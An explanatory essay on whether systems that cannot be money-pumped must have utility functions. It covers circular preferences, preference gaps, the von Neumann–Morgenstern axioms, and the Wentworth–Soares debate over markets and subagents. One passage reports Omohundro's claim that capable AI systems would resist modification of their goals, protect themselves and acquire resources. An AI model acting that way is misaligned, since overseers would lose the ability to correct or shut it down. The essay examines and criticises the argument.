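# Coherence theorems: does a system that cannot be money-pumped have a utility function?

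## Preferences, utility functions and the trader who can be pumped

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Each argument starts from a rule of consistency, for instance that preferences should not run in a circle, and is meant to show that an agent that breaks the rule will in some situation throw away something it values. Economists and philosophers have used these arguments since the 1950s to defend the standard account of rational choice, in which an agent behaves as if it had put a number on every option and always chose the option with the highest number. Around 2007, people thinking about artificial intelligence began using them to work out what very capable AI systems would be like before anyone had built one. The arguments seemed to show that a system that had stopped wasting its own resources would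 have to act as if it maximised a utility function, which is an assignment of numbers to options such that the system prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number.

How much of that answer is correct depends on what the arguments prove, and an example with three goods and a few cents shows much of this.

### A trader with circular preferences

Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap any of these goods for the one she prefers to it. She starts with A. A dealer offers her C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, and she accepts each offer. She now has A again but is three cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

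A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the system, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and the name to 1965. In that example, which Levy (2014) quotes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Mr S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The department head charges him $25 for each switch.

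Mr S. is not obviously a fool. When two salaries differ by $500, he cares more about rank, but when they differ by $1,000, he cares more about salary. Circular preferences can also arise from ordinary ways of combining considerations. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes an agent who compares options on many aspects and prefers whichever is better on most of them. With a hundred options and a hundred aspects, each option can be better than the one before it on ninety-nine aspects, and the agent can still prefer the first option to the last.

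The trader has followed a dominated strategy, which is one that does worse than another available strategy in some respect she cares about and better in none. If she had refused every offer, she would still have A and her three cents. But as long as she judges each offer on its own, her preferences require her to accept, because every swap gets her something she likes better. This is a forcing money pump, in which the system's own preferences compel every losing step, so that no other permissible choice would avoid the loss. If the system has no preference either way about some swap, it may accept or refuse, so it might lose and it might not. A system is unexploitable if it is immune to every forcing money pump.

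The trader's willingness to pay a cent matters because a trader could claim to prefer C to A yet refuse to pay anything for the change, and then the dealer would get nothing. Gustafsson rules this out with the principle that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. That version can be worse in time, effort or anything else the agent cares about, since an agent that does not care about money would not consider itself worse off for giving it away.

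### Preference, indifference and gaps

The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two basic comparative notions, "better" and "equal in value to", which correspond to preference and indifference. An agent may also neither prefer one option to the other nor be indifferent between them, and much of the dispute over coherence arguments is about this third case.

Suppose someone has two job offers, in Oslo and in Lisbon, and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, adding even a hundred euros a year to the Oslo salary will make her prefer Oslo. But she may well prefer Oslo with the bonus to Oslo without it and still have no preference between either of them and Lisbon. This is a preference gap, a lack of preference between two options that, unlike indifference, remains when either is slightly improved.

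No utility function can describe her preferences. She prefers neither Oslo nor Lisbon to the other, so the two must have the same utility. For the same reason, Oslo with the bonus must have the same utility as Lisbon, and therefore the same utility as Oslo alone. But she prefers Oslo with the bonus to Oslo alone, so its utility would also have to be higher.

A single choice won't show the gap. If both employers want an answer by Friday, she will pick something, and an economist who works with revealed preference (preference inferred from what a system chooses, not from what it reports or represents internally) could mistake her pick for a preference. To tell a gap from a preference or a tie, the economist would need to see more choices, with small bonuses added to one offer and then to the other.

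### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematical centre of the standard account is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns gambles, where an agent knows the probability of each outcome, and it uses four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This rules out preference gaps.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
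- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, with enough weight on X, is better than Y, and another, with enough weight on Z, is worse than Y. No outcome is so good or so terrible that every chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else.

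Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are numbers for the outcomes such that the agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the numbers. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to it, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. A coin toss that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails is then worth half of 2 plus half of 1.5, or 1.75, so the agent will trade an apple for it.

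This is a representation theorem, a proof that choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when they can be described as maximising some quantity. An agent that breaks an axiom can't be described this way, but the theorem doesn't establish whether breaking it makes the agent worse off, for example by letting a dealer exploit it for a loss.

Money-pump arguments are meant to fill that gap by defending the axioms one at a time, and Gustafsson has made the most thorough attempt. His pump for completeness uses none of the other three axioms. He then assumes completeness to argue for transitivity, both of these to argue for independence, and all three to argue for continuity, though he calls this last argument only "almost a money-pump argument". Without completeness, the arguments for the other three axioms therefore lack a premise.

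### The claim about AI systems

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving programs, brought these ideas into the discussion of advanced AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. He explained his reasoning in a conference talk that September (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). The original theorems begin from axioms that a rational agent is supposed to accept, but Omohundro pointed out that it is hard to argue that an AI system which developed in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it much stronger to show that breaking them leaves a system worse off.

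So he rebuilt the argument around "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. The resources he had in mind were space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). His example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who drives round the bay until the petrol runs out. This is a better model for a machine than the department head's office, because it has no dealer and the waste happens whether or not anybody profits. He added vulnerabilities in betting, where a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the agent accepts and that lose it money whatever the outcome. He concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function and a set of probabilities.

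Omohundro repeated the claim in a talk at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in 2008. The version in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) presents the expected utility theorem as saying that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else others can exploit it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a different proposition. Omohundro (2007) relied on this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* to argue that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, resist harm to themselves and acquire resources, whatever goals their designers had given them.

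At another meeting in November 2007, Omohundro noted that the theorem requires completeness, meaning that all outcomes are comparable. He defended this by saying that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes and "has to make a choice". But a forced choice does not show whether the system prefers one outcome, is indifferent between them or cannot compare them. The woman with the job offers also has to choose, and she does, yet a hundred euros still does not settle the comparison for her.

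Most people in AI safety know the argument in the form that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave it in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The essay begins with a trader who has circular preferences. He prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and he pays a penny to end up with the slice he started with. Yudkowsky treats this as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". He argues that an agent whose behaviour does not fit any consistent utilities and probabilities must be following a dominated strategy, so an agent that avoids dominated strategies will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser.

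In one of his other examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. No single exchange rate fits these trades, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with.

The other example is a hospital administrator, Robert, with $100 million to spend and a single aim of saving lives. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves an expected hundred people. If Robert's choices do not fit any consistent price per life, then he could move the same money around and save more people. (Yudkowsky is careful to say that this is a fact about Robert's outward behaviour. If every option he takes costs less than $500,000 a life and every option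 he rejects costs more than $600,000, any price in between describes him, and he need have no number in his head.)

Robert's mistake was failing to get something he could have had, but nobody took anything from him. He and Alice both follow dominated strategies, a term that covers losing what one has as well as passing up what one could surely have had. The vulnerabilities Omohundro described were losses of resources. Yudkowsky's essay moves between losses and missed gains without marking the change, but a system can be safe from such losses and still miss sure gains.

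Other summaries blur a related distinction. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, on the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, defines a coherence theorem as one showing that an agent must be viewable as consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". It then lists the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which involves no penalty. The list also includes Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern undominated strategies. But as Arbital states it, that theorem starts from a given utility function on outcomes, so it cannot show that an agent has one.

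### What ruling out circles buys

Suppose a system judges swaps one at a time. A forcing money pump needs a circle in the system's strict preferences, because each swap must take it to something it prefers, and the last must leave it with a worsened version of what it had at the start, which it likes less than the original. A system with no such circle is therefore safe from forcing pumps, but a system with one can be exploited if its preferences have some margin.

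With finitely many options, the absence of circles lets us sort them. There must be at least one bottom option, meaning one that the system doesn't prefer to any other. Otherwise we could start anywhere and keep stepping down to something worse, and since the options are finite, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which is a circle. We give a bottom option the number 1 and set it aside. The remaining options have no circles either, so we give a bottom option among them the number 2, and continue until none are left. Whenever the system prefers one option to another, the preferred one has the higher number.

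These numbers are useful because anyone who predicts the system's choices from them will never predict the opposite of a preference it has. Sorting guarantees that a preferred option gets a higher number than the alternative. But a utility function also requires that an option get a higher number only if the system prefers it, which sorting doesn't guarantee.

Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who in those cases prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three, so her preferences run in a circle. If instead she cannot decide whether the sweeter taste of three lumps is worth the extra sugar, she has a preference gap between one lump and three. She still prefers one lump to two and two to three, but there is no longer a circle that anyone could force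 her round. Her preferences are not transitive, because she does not prefer one lump to three, and they are not complete, because of the gap. Sorting gives one lump the number 3, two lumps the number 2 and three lumps the number 1. These numbers rank one lump above three, which is a preference she does not have, and so would any other numbers that respect her two preferences.

Requiring completeness would fix this. Stuart Armstrong's post *Money pumping* assumes completeness and shows that immunity to a certain kind of pump is then equivalent to transitivity. If the coffee drinker must rank every pair and does not prefer one lump to three, she likes three at least as much as one. The dealer can then move her from three lumps to two, from two to one, and from one back to three. If she is indifferent to the last swap, the dealer has to add a small gift to make sure she accepts it, as Armstrong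 suggests. If she had no ranking between one lump and three, a small gift might not be enough to make her swap.

### The missing step, for finitely many options

If a system's preferences contain no circles, one further assumption is enough to give it a utility function. The proof is short. In it, one option is worse than another when the system prefers the other.

A system with strict preferences over a finite set of options has a utility function if those preferences meet two conditions. The first is that they are transitive, meaning that if the system prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. The second is that whenever the system prefers B to A, every option C is worse than B, better than A, or both. One such utility function is u(x), the number of options that are worse than x.

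Suppose first that the system prefers x to y. By transitivity, every option worse than y is also worse than x. The option y is worse than x but not worse than itself, so it adds one to the count for x but not to the count for y. Hence u(x) is greater than u(y).

Now suppose that u(x) is greater than u(y). Then some option z is worse than x but not worse than y. Since the system prefers x to z, the assumption about third options, with y as C, implies that the system prefers either x to y or y to z. It does not prefer y to z, because z is not worse than y. So it prefers x to y, which completes the proof.

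The assumption about third options amounts to a ban on preference gaps. Suppose the system has no preference between A and C, and let B be A with any improvement, however small. By the assumption, C is either worse than B or better than A. C is not better than A, so it must be worse than B, which means the improvement has broken the tie. The woman with the job offers violates this assumption. She prefers Oslo with the bonus to Oslo without it, but she considers Lisbon neither worse than Oslo with the bonus nor better than Oslo without it.

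The violation can cost her money. Suppose she keeps what she has whenever she lacks a preference, a reasonable habit that protects her from ending up with an offer she likes less. She holds the plain Oslo offer. A recruiter can exchange it for Lisbon, and then Lisbon for Oslo with the bonus, both at no charge, but cannot exchange plain Oslo for Oslo with the bonus directly. She does not prefer Lisbon to plain Oslo, so she refuses the first swap. Had she held Lisbon, she would have refused the second swap too, since she does not prefer Oslo with the bonus to Lisbon. She therefore keeps the plain Oslo offer and misses the extra hundred euros a year that the two free swaps were certain to give her.

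More generally, suppose a system with this habit prefers B to A, and some C is neither better than A nor worse than B. The system refuses to trade A for C or C for B, so it misses the sure gain from A to B. Knowing both offers in advance does not help while it keeps this habit, because it can foresee that it would stop at C, which it does not prefer to A.

So the extra assumption that closes the gap is the sure-gain condition that a system never passes up a gain it could certainly have had. If the system moves only to what it prefers, little else has to be assumed. Transitivity follows once circles are ruled out. Suppose the system prefers X to Y and Y to Z. By the assumption about third options, Z is either worse than X or better than Y. Z cannot be better than Y without a circle, so it is worse than X. A system with finitely many options therefore has a utility function if it moves only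 to what it prefers, has no circles, and never misses a two-step gain of this kind.

The conclusion fails without the sure-gain condition, and it may fail even for a system as familiar as a financial market, which can be impossible to money-pump and still have no utility function. The conclusion also depends on the agent's habit of keeping what it has. An agent with a preference gap that remembers what it turned down can choose differently and avoid the loss. The numbers in the proof rank only options with certain outcomes, so showing that the agent maximises expected utility still requires independence and continuity, or an argument that can replace them.

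### A trader who sees the dealer coming

For some years, many philosophers did not accept that even the circular trader, who has no utility function, must lose money. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person with circular preferences who sees what is coming can refuse to keep trading. Rabinowicz describes this as the modern view, which had displaced the older one.

Backward induction makes the objection precise. The trader knows all the offers in advance, works out what she would do at the last one, and reasons back from there. For simplicity, assume the dealer charges only one cent, at the final swap. She would hold B at that point and would pay, because she prefers A less a cent to B. At the swap before, she would hold C. She would refuse to trade it for B, because she would then end up with A less a cent, and she prefers C to that. Swapping A for C at the first offer therefore means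 ending with C, which she prefers to A. She makes that swap, refuses the next, and pays nothing.

Rabinowicz reports that in the autumn of 1997 he found a modified pump that works on a trader with foresight. In Gustafsson's version, the dealer makes three offers in total and repeats any that she rejects. By the same reasoning as before, she will end with B if she rejects the first swap, and with A less a cent if she accepts it. She prefers A less a cent to B, so she accepts and ends up paying.

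But to reason back from the end, the trader has to predict what she would do at points she could reach only by having already chosen badly, and it isn't clear why she should expect to choose sensibly there. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later built a pump that avoids this problem by charging in advance. The trader holds A, and accepting any offer ends the dealing. The dealer first offers to leave her alone with A for a cent. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that, he offers C for A. She reasons from the bottom of the table to the top.

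| Offer | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a cent and keep A | A less a cent | B | A less a cent |
| Swap A for B | B | C | B |
| Swap A for C | C | A | C |

She pays the cent at once, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. If she could reach the last offer without having made a mistake, she would take C. She could have foreseen this, so refusing B just before was a mistake after all. Similarly, if she could reach the offer of B without a mistake, she would take it. She could have foreseen that too, so refusing to pay the cent was a mistake. The argument never assumes that she will choose rationally after making a mistake. Gustafsson shows that with a longer chain of the same kind, she would pay more than $1,000,000, provided her preferences don't change when a penny is added to every option.

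Some defenders of the trader reply that she may prefer A less a cent to B, but not when she could have kept A for free, which they treat as a different outcome. Describing outcomes this finely can remove any circle of preferences, so Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Sometimes a finer description is plainly right. Levy discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and home to Rome, because staying at home looks cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home therefore means something different to Maurice in the two comparisons, and his circle is only apparent. The trader who pays a cent for her own property has no such reason to treat her outcomes as different.

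Levy uses Maurice against a different version of the argument, which Gustafsson proposed in 2013 and which involves no sequence of trades. In this version, the circular trader chooses among A, B and C at once and will be dissatisfied whatever she picks, because she always prefers another option. Levy answers that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three, and that Maurice can happily go to Rome. That seems right. In any case, dissatisfaction is not a loss of resources, so the pump that charges in advance is the stronger argument about whether a system wastes what it has.

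Arif Ahmed offers a more awkward reply. His trader regulates herself, which means that she avoids, where she can, any option that may lead to a result she would have rejected from the full menu. She would not choose A less a cent from a menu that includes A, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that she is still irrational by the reasoning behind the table, and he sets aside as irrelevant Ahmed's rejoinder that she keeps her money. That may be fair for Gustafsson's purpose, which is to find out what rationality requires, but keeping the money is what matters to someone who wants to predict what a capable machine will do. Gustafsson also describes a larger pump, with two worsened versions of each good and some uncertain events, which he says makes self-regulating traders pay too.

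All of these pumps assume that the trader judges each offer only by what she can still get from there. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser instead settles on a plan at the start and keeps to it. Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit such a person but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. To escape the pump that charges in advance, the trader would have to refuse three times, the third time keeping A even though she prefers C. An observer who saw only those choices would have no reason to think that her preferences were cyclic.

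## A market that cannot be pumped and has no utility function

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, became interested in coherence arguments because he wanted to know the utility function of the world's financial markets, as he and David Lorell recall in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Markets are very hard to money-pump, because anyone who finds a series of trades that reliably takes money out of them will repeat it until prices move and it stops working. If a system that cannot be money-pumped must have a utility function, then markets have one.

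In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that there is no such function to find. A market made up of utility maximisers accepts only what leaves no member worse off, so nobody can lead it in a circle, but what it accepts depends on how wealth is spread among its members. (He has since withdrawn part of the essay, because it overlooked contracts that the members could sign with one another.)

### Two markets with the same goods

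Suppose a market has two traders, Alice and Bob, who together hold 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is 2 ln p + ln m, and Bob's is ln p + 2 ln m. Both want more of each good and value an extra unit less the more of that good they have, but Alice is keener on peppers and Bob on mushrooms.

A trader with a utility function of this form spends a fixed fraction of her wealth on each good, whatever the prices. Alice spends two thirds of hers on peppers and one third on mushrooms, and Bob does the opposite. If Alice owns a share s of the total wealth, peppers make up 2s/3 + (1 − s)/3 = (1 + s)/3 of that total, and mushrooms make up the remaining (2 − s)/3. There are as many mushrooms as peppers, so a mushroom costs (2 − s)/(1 + s) peppers.

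| | Alice has 90% of the wealth | Bob has 90% of the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Alice holds | 94.7 peppers, 81.8 mushrooms | 18.2 peppers, 5.3 mushrooms |
| Bob holds | 5.3 peppers, 18.2 mushrooms | 81.8 peppers, 94.7 mushrooms |
| Price of a mushroom | 0.58 peppers | 1.73 peppers |
| Give a mushroom, get a pepper | Accepts | Refuses |
| Give a pepper, get a mushroom | Refuses | Accepts |

The last two rows concern an outsider who offers to swap one mushroom for one pepper, in either direction. The market accepts a swap if Alice and Bob can divide the resulting goods so that at least one of them gains and neither loses. When Alice is rich, the market will give a mushroom for a pepper, because Alice can supply the mushroom, keep the pepper and be better off. It refuses the reverse swap because any division would leave at least one of them worse off. At the market price, each trader already holds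 the cheapest combination of goods that makes them that well off, so if neither is to lose, their combined goods must be worth at least as much as before. Giving up a pepper for a mushroom worth 0.58 peppers would lower that combined value by 0.42 peppers.

No utility function over total holdings can describe this. It would have to assign 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms a higher number than 100 of each to match the choices made when Alice is rich, and a lower number to match the choices made when Bob is rich.

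Still, nobody can pump Alice and Bob. Suppose an outsider made a series of trades with them and left them with 99 peppers and 100 mushrooms. They accepted every trade, so neither is worse off than at the start. If Alice then got the missing pepper back, they would have 100 of each again, with Alice better off than at the start and Bob no worse off. But then they could have divided their original goods that way themselves, and they would have done so before the outsider arrived. So the series of trades is impossible. The same reasoning covers any number of traders and goods, provided the traders have already made every exchange among themselves that helps someone and hurts no one.

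The example of peppers and mushrooms comes from a conversation between Wentworth and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares (2023) gives his traders the same tastes as Alice and Bob above, but he differentiates the logarithms incorrectly. His outsider then offers 2.5 peppers per mushroom in a market where the price is supposed to be 3, and neither trader would sell mushrooms for 2.5. The error does not affect his conclusion, which the table supports.

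### Hidden state and path dependence

Path dependence means that what a system accepts depends on how it reached its present position as well as on what it visibly holds now. *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. Anyone who doesn't know where he came from will think he keeps changing his mind.

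Wentworth's remedy is to split a state wherever the past makes a difference, so "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" become two states that look the same from outside. Splitting eventually gives us full states, and preferences between full states no longer depend on the path. The traveller can't go directly from one of these New Yorks to the other, so he never chooses between them and has no preference.

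For Alice and Bob, a full state is a list of who owns what. The market has no preference between the two columns of the table, because moving in either direction would make one trader much poorer, and that trader would refuse. Wealth is a hidden state because an outsider who counts only total peppers and mushrooms will miss it.

Splitting states can explain away too much, just as describing outcomes finely enough can remove any circle of preferences. The split is reasonable in a market because we can find the hidden variable without looking at the choices it is supposed to explain. For example, we can learn that Alice has the money by checking the accounts.

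The table compares a market where Alice is already rich with one where Bob is. It does not show whether a single market, starting from one position, can reach the same totals by two routes and then choose differently. Soares notes that his own example has the same limitation. He had not constructed a better one, but had heard that they exist for non-logarithmic utilities.

Logarithmic utilities are enough if prices move in jumps. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal wealth and 100 of each good between them, and a mushroom costs one pepper. A very rich outsider lets them trade as much as they like at prices he posts, first 10 peppers for a mushroom, then 100, then about 1.16. They adjust their holdings each time and end with about 1,272 of each good between them. Bob held more of the mushrooms while their price was rising, so he now has 61% of the wealth, and a mushroom costs 1.16 peppers.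 If the outsider had made peppers expensive instead, posting 10 mushrooms for a pepper, then 100, then about 1.16, the totals would have been the same, but Alice would have had the 61% and a mushroom would have cost 0.86 peppers.

After mushrooms have been dear, the market will give a pepper for a mushroom, and after peppers have been dear it will do the reverse. Neither trader ever made a swap that they disliked. (If the outsider had moved the price smoothly rather than in jumps, each trader's wealth would have depended only on the latest price, and the route would have made no difference.)

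### The gain the market passes up

Soares's dialogue puts the sure-gain condition in terms of trades. A system that refuses to give 1 mushroom for 1 pepper should agree to give 1 pepper for 2 mushrooms, because making both trades would leave it one mushroom ahead of making neither.

Soares agrees that without some such condition, a system that cannot be money-pumped need not have a utility function. He also admits that he has sometimes used "money pumps" as shorthand for a larger set of requirements, and has not always kept track of the difference.

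One reader of the dialogue objected that the rule needs further assumptions. Someone who has no mushrooms can't trade one for a pepper, and if he has no use for mushrooms, he has no reason to give up a pepper for two of them. The objection is correct, so the rule applies only to goods that the system can hand over and wants more of. Peppers and mushrooms both meet these conditions for Alice and Bob.

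At any moment, their market obeys the rule for small trades. If it refuses to give a mushroom for a pepper, then a mushroom is worth about a pepper or more, so the market will accept two mushrooms for a pepper. But it can break the rule over time. Suppose a merchant visits when Alice has 90% of the wealth and offers 1.5 mushrooms for a pepper. Those mushrooms are worth 0.87 peppers, so the market refuses. Alice then loses most of her fortune to Bob at cards. When the merchant returns, Bob has 90% of the wealth, and the merchant offers 1.5 peppers for a mushroom. A mushroom is now worth 1.73 peppers, so the market refuses again. If it had accepted both offers, it would have had half a pepper and half a mushroom more.

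Soares replies that the total numbers of peppers and mushrooms are the wrong outcomes to consider. Nobody claimed, he says, that a group of traders who each care about these goods must together have preferences over the totals. He thinks the natural guess is that the market has preferences over who holds what, so it can consistently treat a pepper for Alice differently from a pepper for Bob. On this view, the merchant has not shown that the market is inconsistent, because half a pepper and half a mushroom are not a gain for anyone until we know who gets them.

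This is a good reply to the example with the merchant, and it removes the hidden state, since a full list of holdings leaves nothing out. But Wentworth has an answer that accepts the new outcomes. (Soares made up the concrete examples on Wentworth's side of the dialogue, and reports that Wentworth did not think it misrepresented him in any important way.) Consider two offers:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
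- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice blocks the first trade and Bob blocks the second, so the market refuses both. If it had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have had exactly what he started with. Alice would prefer that and Bob would be indifferent, so the market prefers this outcome to its present holdings. But the first trade alone would leave Alice a pepper short and Bob with two extra mushrooms. The market does not prefer that intermediate state to its present holdings, nor does it prefer the final outcome to the intermediate state.

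This is a preference gap, like the one that cost the woman with the job offers her Oslo bonus. So describing outcomes more fully does not give the market a utility function. Its choices depend on who holds what, which a description of total holdings leaves out. A description of individual holdings includes everything the choices depend on, but the market's preferences over individual holdings have gaps.

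Soares does not accept that capable traders would leave Alice's two peppers behind. He says they would take both offers and settle up privately, and whether that works depends on contracts and side payments. He and Wentworth disagree less about existing systems. Wentworth argues that a system that controls valuable resources has an obvious reason to be hard to pump, because its competitors will take whatever it lets them take, but he sees no equally strong reason for it to lose its path dependence. Soares grants that many existing optimisers, meaning systems that steer towards particular results, are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. He does not think this matters much for AI alignment, because he expects AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous to take free valuables.

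### Every finite set of gaps is a committee

The market's preferences have gaps because each trader can block a deal. *Why Subagents?* argues that we can describe any consistent preferences with gaps as the preferences of a committee that acts only when its members agree. Wentworth calls the members subagents.

His example is a person who prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese pizza, and prefers both toppings to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, the person keeps whichever they have. A committee makes the same choices if one member cares only about having pepperoni, the other cares only about having mushrooms, and each has a veto. Both accept a change from cheese to pepperoni, since the mushroom lover loses nothing by it. The mushroom lover favours a change from pepperoni to mushroom, but the pepperoni lover vetoes it.

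The sorting procedure that gave numbers to the coffee drinker's options also works here, but it can produce two different results. From worst to best, they are:

1. cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both
2. cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both

Wentworth calls the numbers from such a sorting a "weak" utility function. Each sorting adds a ranking of pepperoni and mushroom that the original preferences lack. Suppose we give each sorting to a different committee member and require all members to agree before the committee switches toppings. They disagree only about pepperoni and mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

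The general proof repeats this for every gap. Suppose a system has finitely many options and transitive preferences, with a gap between X and Y. (If it is truly indifferent between some options, we treat those as one.) Adding a preference for X over Y cannot create a circle. Any circle would have to contain the new preference, and the rest of it would be a chain of old preferences from Y down to X. By transitivity the system would then already prefer Y to X, and there would be no gap. So we can rank all the options in an order that respects the system's preferences and puts X above Y. By the same argument, we can also rank them with Y above X. For every gap, we make two such rankings and give each to a committee member. All the members then share the system's preferences, and for every gap at least two members disagree.

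This usually gives a committee far larger than necessary. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members that can represent them. As another reader of the dialogue pointed out, an order dimension of 1 means a complete ranking, so a system with finitely many options has a utility function exactly when a committee of one can represent it. The pizza eater's preferences have dimension 2. If the menu had ten toppings, and he always wanted more of them but would never give one up for another, he would need a committee of ten to represent his preferences over the 1,024 possible pizzas. With infinitely many options, the committee may have to be infinite.

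This result depends on transitivity. The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two and two to three, but cannot decide between one and three. No committee of this kind can represent these preferences, because every member would have to rank one lump above two and two above three, and therefore one above three. Wentworth avoids the problem by counting one option as preferred to another whenever a chain of preferences leads from the second up to the first.

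We can predict from the members' utilities which swaps the pizza eater will refuse, but not which pizza he will end up with. If he has plain cheese and a waiter offers him pepperoni, he will take it and then turn down mushroom. If the waiter offers mushroom first, he will end up with mushroom. If the waiter offers both at once and lets him have one, his choice will depend on something other than the members' utilities.

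Human behaviour looks path-dependent, and Wentworth suggests that a committee of utility maximisers approximates it in most situations. If we could scan a human brain and work out its preferences, he would bet on finding several optimisers that negotiate with each other rather than a single one. He may be right, but the theorem is little evidence for this. Any finite, transitive preferences can be represented by a committee, whatever produces them, just as a price per life can describe the choices of a hospital administrator who has no such number in his head. Only evidence about how the brain works could show that it contains the committee's members.

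*Why Subagents?* deals only with outcomes that are certain, and Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem. For gambles with known probabilities, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already proved something close to what he wanted. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except completeness, then under fairly mild conditions they match those of a set of expected-utility maximisers that must all agree. Their result does not cover path dependence or agents that form their own probabilities.

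### When one person can stand in for a market

Economists often model a whole population as one "representative agent" who earns the total income and chooses what to buy. Wentworth writes that the market has no utility function, and that economists describe this by saying no representative agent exists. The two ideas overlap, but the economists' results concern somewhat different questions.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, credit the oldest of these results to W. M. Gorman, who asked in the 1950s when total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided. An Engel curve shows how much of a good a person buys at each level of income, with prices fixed. Gorman's answer is that, for each good, everyone's Engel curve must be a straight line with the same slope. People may differ in what they buy to begin with, but they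 must all spend an extra pound in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. Moving a pound from one person to another then leaves total demand unchanged.

Gorman's condition holds if everybody has the same tastes and buys goods in the same proportions at every income, or if everybody puts all extra income into the same good. Alice and Bob don't meet the condition because, although their Engel curves are straight, Alice spends two thirds of any extra wealth on peppers and Bob spends only one third. If Bob had Alice's tastes, a mushroom would cost half a pepper however they divided the wealth, and the market would have a utility function over its total holdings. Its preferences over who holds what would still have gaps, because neither trader would agree to become poorer for the other's benefit.

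Jackson and Yariv require more of the representative than Gorman did. She must have the same type of utility function as the people she represents, and her utility from the average holding must equal a weighted average of theirs, however the goods are divided. They prove that this is possible only if everybody's utility is linear, so that the hundredth pepper is worth as much as the first. Economists hardly ever use linear utilities in these models. Alice and Bob's logarithmic utilities are not linear, and neither are most of the other standard forms.

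This is a serious problem for economists who assume a representative agent of a familiar type, but it does not show that the group has no utility function. In one of Jackson and Yariv's examples, several people share a single reward, and each has constant relative risk aversion, which means that her reluctance to gamble a given fraction of the reward does not depend on its size. If some are more cautious than others, a weighted sum of their utilities does not have this property, so no agent with constant relative risk aversion can represent the group. But the weighted sum is still a utility function for the group. The theorem therefore does not establish Wentworth's claim, which needs the direct argument from wealth and vetoes.

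The economist Kirman objects more broadly to representative agents. He argues that treating a varied group as one individual is unjustified even when every member maximises utility, and that it usually leads to misleading conclusions. In Alice and Bob's market, for example, an analyst who fitted a utility function to the market's choices while Alice was rich would wrongly predict its response to both one-for-one swaps once Bob had the money.

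The fitted function would work as long as Alice's share of the wealth stayed the same. When she has 90%, the market demands peppers and mushrooms exactly as one person with utility 1.9 ln p + 1.1 ln m would. When she has 10%, that utility becomes 1.1 ln p + 1.9 ln m. A tax authority could therefore give the market a lasting utility function over total peppers and mushrooms by redistributing wealth after every trade to keep Alice's share at 90%.

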